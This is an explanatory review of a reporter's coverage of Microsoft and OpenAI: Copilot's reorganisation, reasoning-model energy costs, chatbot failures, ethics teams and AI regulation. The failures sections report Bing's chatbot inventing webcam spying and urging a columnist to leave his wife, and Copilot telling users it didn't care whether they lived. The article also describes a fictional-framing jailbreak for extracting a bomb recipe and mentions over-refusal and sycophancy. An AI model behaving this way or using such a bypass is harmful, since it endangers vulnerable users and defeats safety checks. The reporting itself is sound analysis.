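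The feature gives a much less flattering account of part of the history that Chafkin and Bass had covered in June 2023. In the earlier version, OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-4 in 2022 won over Bill Gates, and Microsoft came to look dominant. In the feature, Microsoft's executives saw the new model before the public did and their teams experimented with it for months, but then OpenAI released ChatGPT and left Microsoft "playing catch-up". Nadella responded by pushing his teams to combine their AI features into a single assistant, Copilot, but the versions in different programs behaved differently, and a former design leader said it "felt like there were 13 different Copilots".

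Much of the difference between the two features probably comes from their sources. The 2023 account of the partnership relied heavily on executives who had made the deal. For the other feature, Carr and Bass also interviewed former employees, who asked for anonymity to protect their careers. One of them, a former Copilot product manager, estimated that three-quarters of the hundreds of people in his organization paid for ChatGPT themselves because Microsoft wouldn't reimburse them. That figure is one person's guess about his colleagues. Jeff Teper, a senior Office executive, replied that employees commonly try competitors' products.

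On the day in January when DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store, Copilot wasn't in the top 200, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Nadella answered that people had once said the same about Microsoft and Zoom in video calls, and that Microsoft "won that in the enterprise". Siegler objected that app-store rankings mostly reflect what consumers choose for themselves. He thought Microsoft could still compete for business customers, with whom it has long-standing relationships, but not for consumers.

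### Copilot and Microsoft's models in 2026

Microsoft has since acted on the complaint about 13 Copilots. In March 2026 it put the consumer and business versions under one executive, Jacob Andreou, while Suleyman moved to developing Microsoft's own models, according to the software-licensing consultancy SAMexpert. The Next Web reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* that Andreou, formerly of Snap, has removed redundant versions and is building a single app for chat, coding and longer tasks. The reorganisation suggests that the anonymous design leader described a real problem. It also ended Suleyman's two years in charge of consumer products, a role Bass had reported in 2024.

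Microsoft has also continued to pursue cheaper models. Suleyman told Semafor in June 2026 that Microsoft could be the lowest-cost company at the frontier by designing its models and chips to work together. Microsoft had recently told some divisions that they would lose access to Claude Code and should use Copilot instead, partly to save money. The decision annoyed some employees. According to Business Chief's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, the company has considered hosting a version of DeepSeek, which fits Carr and Bass's account of its earlier experiments.

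Microsoft's reasons for relying less on OpenAI had accumulated over years. Fortune (2026) lists disputes over how much computing OpenAI could have, how quickly it shared its inventions, and how much of the restructured company Microsoft should own. OpenAI was also selling its models directly to the businesses that Microsoft wanted as Copilot customers.

In their 2023 feature, Chafkin and Bass dismissed two competitors too quickly, writing that Anthropic was "just getting off the ground" and that Elon Musk's AI lab looked like a stunt. Carr and Bass reported that by 2025 Musk's chatbot, Grok, consistently ranked above Copilot in the app store. By 2026 Microsoft had to steer its own employees away from Anthropic's coding tool.

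### Chips and electricity

OpenAI's need for chips soon went beyond what Microsoft could supply. In January 2024 Bass, Edward Ludlow, Gillian Tan and Rachel Metz reported that Altman was raising money for a network of chip factories because he expected a shortage to last well into the future. In October 2025 Bass and Shirin Ghaffary covered OpenAI's agreement with the chip company Broadcom, which sent Broadcom's shares up sharply. Both were attempts to secure more computing for OpenAI, but working with an established chip company is a much smaller undertaking than building a network of factories.

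*The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025), her most detailed recent report on energy, describes a study of how much energy is used by reasoning models, which generate a long working-out before they answer. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce led the study. The researchers gave the same 1,000 prompts, ranging from who won a particular Super Bowl to difficult mathematics, to 40 freely available models on the same hardware, and tracked the energy consumed with a program called CodeCarbon. On average, models that reasoned used 30 times as much energy as models that couldn't reason or had reasoning turned off. Most of the increase came from the extra text they produced.

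The average conceals large differences. These are the results that Metz and Bass gave for individual models, in watt hours for all 1,000 prompts:

| Model | Reasoning off or low | Reasoning on or high | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, smaller version | 50 (off) | 7,626 | about 150 times |
| Microsoft Phi 4, a reasoning version | about 18 (off) | 9,462 | about 530 times |
| OpenAI gpt-oss, largest version | 5,313 (low) | 8,504 | 1.6 times |

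At full effort, OpenAI's model used about as much energy as the other two. Its increase was much the smallest, but comparing only the increases is misleading because its "low" setting reduces reasoning without turning it off. The figures also don't include how many more problems each model solved by reasoning, which would help in judging whether the extra energy was worthwhile. Luccioni advised choosing the right model for the task, since many questions don't need the most demanding one.

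With reasoning turned on, the DeepSeek model used about 7.6 watt hours per prompt, enough to run a 50-watt bulb for nine minutes. Google had estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini service used 0.24 watt hours. The two numbers aren't comparable, because Google measured its own service on its own machines, using its users' prompts.

Metz and Bass related the study to the data-centre boom. An earlier Bloomberg investigation found that wholesale electricity prices near data centres rose by as much as 267% in five years, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon acknowledged that the construction could make their climate goals harder to meet. Nadella said in November that the industry needed to earn "social permission to consume energy".

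The study's main numbers changed after publication. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), dated 4 December, gave the average increase as 100 times, while *Fortune*'s version, published the next day, gave it as 30 times. The DeepSeek result fell further, from 308,186 watt hours to 7,626, but the figures for Microsoft's and OpenAI's models stayed the same. The lower numbers are almost certainly the corrected ones, since the original DeepSeek figure was more than 30 times the Phi 4 result. The researchers may have found a mistake in their data, but *Fortune*'s version has no note explaining the change. The old figures still appear elsewhere, for instance in the Malaysian newspaper The Star's copy of the story, *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (2025).

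## What has she reported about AI failures, ethics teams and regulation?

### The Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft unveiled a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology for its Bing search engine and Edge browser. In *Microsoft just unveiled its big play for A.I.*, Bass (2023) wrote that the chatbot ran on a more advanced model than ChatGPT and cited sources for its answers. Her examples came from Microsoft's demonstration, in which the chatbot listed events in Arizona for that weekend's Super Bowl and suggested egg substitutes, but gave an uncertain answer about whether an Ikea love seat would fit in a 2019 Honda Odyssey.

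Altman told the audience that he and Microsoft shared a vision of AI "that is safe". Bass warned, without attributing the warning to anyone, that false information could get into the answers, and that users might be unable to tell where a definitive-sounding answer came from or whether it was true. She also relayed a CNBC report that Google's executives felt they had more to lose from mistakes than a start-up did, because billions of people already used Google. Bing had far fewer users, and in their June 2023 feature Chafkin and Bass called it an ideal laboratory, "too small for Microsoft to care all that much about screwing up".

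Her warning about false answers was right, but it didn't cover how hostile the chatbot could be. According to the feature, Bing tended to become stranger when users pointed out its mistakes. It told The Verge that it was spying on Microsoft employees through their webcams, which it presumably made up. It told a technology analyst about a revenge fantasy involving an alter ego called Venom. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it suggested that he leave his wife for another alter ego, Sydney.

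Nine days after the launch, Bass wrote *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* (Bass, 2023), a short report on a blog post in which OpenAI promised to reduce "both glaring and subtle biases" in ChatGPT. The company admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered and answered others it should have refused. It also planned to let users customise the chatbot, within limits. Bass added that right-wing commentators were accusing OpenAI of building liberal views into the system.

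The two promises partly conflict, because reducing bias means making the standard answers fairer to everyone, while customisation lets people get answers that others find biased. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem, warning that too much customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs" that amplify what people already believe. Bass quoted the warning but did not quote any outside researcher on whether OpenAI's plans were likely to work.

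By June, Navrina Singh, a former Microsoft AI manager, had told Bass and Chafkin that the rush to add AI to everything was causing an "oversight deficit", because people who work fast take shortcuts. Singh runs Credo AI, which sells software for tracking companies' AI systems, so she had a commercial interest in making this claim. In the feature, she doesn't name any check that Microsoft skipped.

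Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, blamed the critics, who he said had pushed Bing to say "the worst possible thing". He compared the episode to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users taught it antisemitic abuse within 24 hours. Some of the people who published Bing's oddest replies were testing its limits, but correcting a factual error is ordinary use, and after Tay, Microsoft had good reason to expect hostile users. Critics cited in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* thought the company might not have studied long conversations enough before the launch. Microsoft then temporarily limited the length of conversations, which suggests it saw a fault in the product too.

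Jeff Teper, the Office executive, defended the product more modestly to Chafkin and Bass. "You shouldn't trust this stuff blindly," he said, pointing out that it was called Copilot, not Autopilot. That leaves users to catch errors. Chafkin and Bass worried about what would happen if nobody checked engineering calculations, and noted that Bing's flaws hadn't slowed Microsoft's plans to put the same technology into Office.

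### Copilot's harmful replies

A year after the Bing launch, Microsoft was investigating another set of disturbing chatbot replies. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described three exchanges that users had published. In one, Copilot accused a user of lying and asked not to be contacted again. In another, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". It used one, apologised, used three more, and then said it didn't care whether the user lived or died.

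In the third and most serious exchange, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he didn't, and finished with a devil emoji.

Microsoft said that users had deliberately written prompts to get around its safety systems, and that people using Copilot "as intended" would not see such replies. It also said it had strengthened its filters. Davalos and Bass reported that AI researchers call the technique prompt injection. They gave an example from Hyrum Anderson, co-author of a book on attacks against machine learning. A chatbot will probably refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but it may reveal the recipe if the user asks for a story scene in which a character collects the ingredients.

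Fraser denied using any trick, and the published exchange supports him. His question had no fictional scene or hidden instruction, and it is close to what a person in real distress might type. Microsoft's explanation is more plausible for the emoji exchange, since the request looks like a test of whether Copilot would obey an unusual rule. The reporters couldn't confirm that because the user hadn't responded to them. Even if it was a test, Copilot failed it badly by telling the user it didn't care whether they lived.

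This is better reporting on a failure than the February 2023 story about ChatGPT, because Davalos and Bass put the company's account to someone who could contradict it. They also covered other companies' products, noting that Google's Gemini had just drawn criticism for historically inaccurate pictures of people and that a study of five leading models had rated just over half of their answers to election questions inaccurate. But three published conversations can't show how often Copilot went wrong, and Microsoft's phrase "a small number of prompts" doesn't help much either.

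In the emoji exchange, Copilot called itself "an AI companion". Three months later, Nadella described AI in less human terms to Bass and Emily Chang. NDTV ran their story on 22 May 2024 under the headline *Stop Treating AI Like Humans, "It's A Tool"*. OpenAI had unveiled an assistant that could laugh and sing the week before, and Bass and Chang described Nadella's view as "subtly different" from OpenAI's. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above its models' capability and autonomy, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

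### Extinction risk in the June 2023 feature

Chafkin and Bass opened their feature with two views of ChatGPT: that its release was comparable to the Industrial Revolution or the atomic bomb, and that it was "a vehicle for viral hype". They reported Altman's warning that future versions of GPT-4 could wipe out the human race, but leaned toward the second view. Anyone who played with the app for a few minutes, they wrote, would find it obvious that "the potential for Armageddon has its limits". It struggled with middle-school maths, didn't know what had happened the week before, and constantly made things up. They concluded that ChatGPT could "shake the world without killing all humans", a line that BusinessLIVE, a South African news site, used in its headline.

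This doesn't address Altman's warning, which was about future versions. A current model's faults are reassuring only if they are likely to last, and the feature contains evidence that they weren't. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could suggest the next few sentences of a text. About three years later, GPT-4 passed the biology exam that Bill Gates had set as a test of understanding.

Two of the three examples no longer hold, most clearly the one about maths. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The example about last week's news was already weak in June 2023. ChatGPT had learned from text collected before a certain date, but Bing's chatbot could search the web, and Bass had reported in February that it could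 list events for the coming weekend.

False statements have proved harder to eliminate, but they are an odd reason for calm. People who worry about extinction mostly fear that developers will build very capable systems that they can't control, and a chatbot that its makers can't get to tell the truth is a small example of that problem.

None of this means Altman was right, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics without being a threat to anyone. Chafkin and Bass fairly noted that OpenAI itself preferred the grander view of its product, and a company may benefit when people think its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. But that motive doesn't settle whether the warning is true, and the reporters quoted no researcher on either side.

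These are a few joking sentences by two authors in a long business article, so it would be a mistake to treat them as Bass's considered position on the risks of AI.

### Ethics teams at Google and Microsoft

In 2021 Bass helped cover a dispute over AI ethics at Google. In December 2020 the company had pushed out Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team wanted Gebru back in a more senior position. Instead Google put an executive, Marian Croak, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI and told employees it would change its policies on diversity and research. It then fired Mitchell. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* credits Axios and Bloomberg with reporting the policy changes, and Bloomberg's story that day was *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021).

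In *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in April that Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, had resigned. Both had considered him an ally. Bloomberg had obtained his email to staff, which is much stronger evidence than a recollection of it.

Microsoft had its own organisation for responsible AI, the company's term for the principles, staff and reviews meant to keep its AI safe and fair. In 2016 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the researcher Eric Horvitz founded an advisory committee called Aether. Horvitz says in *Aether Committee* that it brings together specialists in technology, ethics, law and policy to recommend how Microsoft should develop and release AI. The committee helped form the Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and still works with it.

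A separate ethics and society team helped product designers put the principles into practice. Microsoft eliminated that team in March 2023, about a month after launching the Bing chatbot, and the technology newsletter Platformer broke the news. There is no sign that Bass covered it. Fortune's index of her stories includes a 7 March piece about a chatbot for company budgets and a 19 April piece about a feud between Microsoft and Elon Musk, but nothing on the ethics team. Fortune republished only some of her work, so she may have covered the cut in a Bloomberg story that it didn't carry.

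More surprisingly, Chafkin and Bass don't mention the loss of the ethics team in their June feature. Losing the team during a rush of product launches would have been concrete support for Singh's complaint about oversight, and readers could have weighed it against Scott's reply.

### The human rights review

Bass's most detailed story about Microsoft's ethical commitments is *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (Bass, 2021). It reported in October 2021 that the company had agreed to an independent review of its contracts with police, immigration authorities and other agencies. Bloomberg had seen Microsoft's correspondence with the shareholders who asked for the review, and a spokesperson confirmed the plan.

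The shareholders included a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary. They had filed a proposal in June asking Microsoft to evaluate how well it followed its human rights policies, and withdrew it in return for the review. The law firm Foley Hoag would consult the communities most affected, and Microsoft would publish the results in 2022. Microsoft didn't say which contracts the firm would examine, but the shareholders expected them to include about 16 with the two main US immigration and border agencies.

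Microsoft employees had also been protesting the company's work for immigration authorities and its contract to build augmented-reality headsets for the US Army. Nadella defended selling software to the military. Michael Connor, of the shareholder group Open MIC, told Bass that the investors were "putting our faith in Microsoft and Foley Hoag to be conscientious".

The review, Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023), came out in June 2023, later than promised. Its full title limits it to technology licensed to US law enforcement agencies, which looks narrower than the "other government contracts" in Microsoft's 2021 statement. *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, by Connor's group, Open MIC, supports the recommendations but calls the results "extremely disappointing". The group's main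 objection is that Foley Hoag ignored recent guidance on when a technology company shares responsibility for harm that customers do with its products.

According to a critical statement in one of Microsoft's investor documents, Foley Hoag recommended that the company assess military contracts, but there has been no public confirmation that it did. Bass accurately reported what Microsoft had promised and identified the weak point, which was that the company had kept the choice of contracts to itself.

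### Facial recognition

Bass reported in the same article that shareholders also wanted Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition software to any government agency. By then the company had paused sales of that software to police, though it still sold them other programs. Smith had been asking lawmakers to regulate facial recognition since 2018. Two news stories cover much of that campaign, but the republished versions have no byline, so it is unclear whether Bass contributed to them.

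An article in Insurance Journal (2019) describes a Washington State bill that Microsoft was lobbying for. The bill would require companies selling facial recognition to let outsiders test it, explain in plain English what it did, and notify people conspicuously when it was analysing them. A human would have to review decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Ongoing surveillance would require a court order, except in life-threatening emergencies.

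The main dispute was over outside testing. Researchers had found that such software performed worse on darker faces, particularly women's. Nadella ordered his engineers to fix Microsoft's product, while Amazon disputed the researchers' methods. The bill's sponsor, Reuven Carlyle, said Amazon had "deep skepticism" about meaningful restrictions. Smith compared a company that opposed testing to a carmaker "objecting to testing of airbags".

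Microsoft's support for regulation had limits. It opposed a rival Washington state bill that would have stopped state and local governments using facial recognition until the state attorney general had reported that it wasn't biased, according to IAPP's *Microsoft opposes new Washington state facial-recognition bill*, which cites *Wired*. Microsoft preferred rules for selling and using the technology to a ban it would have to get lifted. In March 2020 Washington's governor signed a law on government use of facial recognition, and Smith called it "a significant breakthrough", GeekWire reported.

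The second story dates from that June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) quotes Smith's promise not to sell to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Microsoft had no such customers at the time, so the promise ended no existing sales. An internal committee decided whether to allow other sales, using criteria Microsoft wouldn't disclose. The story also mentions that a Washington State bill based on Smith's ideas had failed twice but leaves out the law he had praised in March, which makes his campaign look less successful than it was.

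### Licences for powerful AI

On 25 May 2023 Smith called for a new US agency to regulate AI and for licences to operate the most powerful models. Neither Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) nor the fuller text in Treasury & Risk (2023) names a reporter, so the story can safely be attributed only to Bloomberg rather than to Bass.

The agency would first define which models were powerful enough to need a licence. A developer would then have to tell the agency about testing before deploying such a model, Smith said in remarks quoted in GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* He also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" in AI that controls critical infrastructure, and the government to ensure that operators tested them regularly. Altman had proposed an agency to the Senate the week before.

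Bloomberg's story gives reasons to doubt how much regulation the companies wanted. Altman had just said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's planned AI rules, and an EU commissioner accused him of "attempting blackmail". Smith replied that companies should explain how proposed rules would work in practice. He also praised a framework from the US standards institute NIST for assessing AI by how people use it and how risky that use is. A licence for powerful models regulates the model itself, however customers use it. A government could do both, but the story doesn't explain how Smith meant to combine them.

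In *Microsoft*, Kahn (2023) reported for *Fortune* that critics called licensing "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A large company can spread the cost of tests, lawyers and paperwork over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up may not be able to afford them. IBM, itself a large company, had a different objection and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, according to CNN (2023).

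Smith answered that licences would ensure responsible conduct without slowing innovation, The Hill reported. He compared them to the licences required for cars and other products. The better defence is that his plan covered only the most powerful models, and a company that can pay to train one can probably pay for a licence. But that depends on where the agency sets the threshold. If it stayed fixed while computing became cheaper, the requirement would apply to smaller companies within a few years.

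In November 2024 Microsoft published a joint statement with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The statement, *AI for startups* (2024), says that "Little Tech and Big Tech" can work together on policy, but concedes that the two firms "might not agree on everything". It is friendly toward the companies that licensing might hurt, but a shared interest in innovation doesn't reduce the cost of a licence.

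The United States still has no such licence. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of AI models and avoided formal licensing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. Smith was dissatisfied and described Washington's approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".
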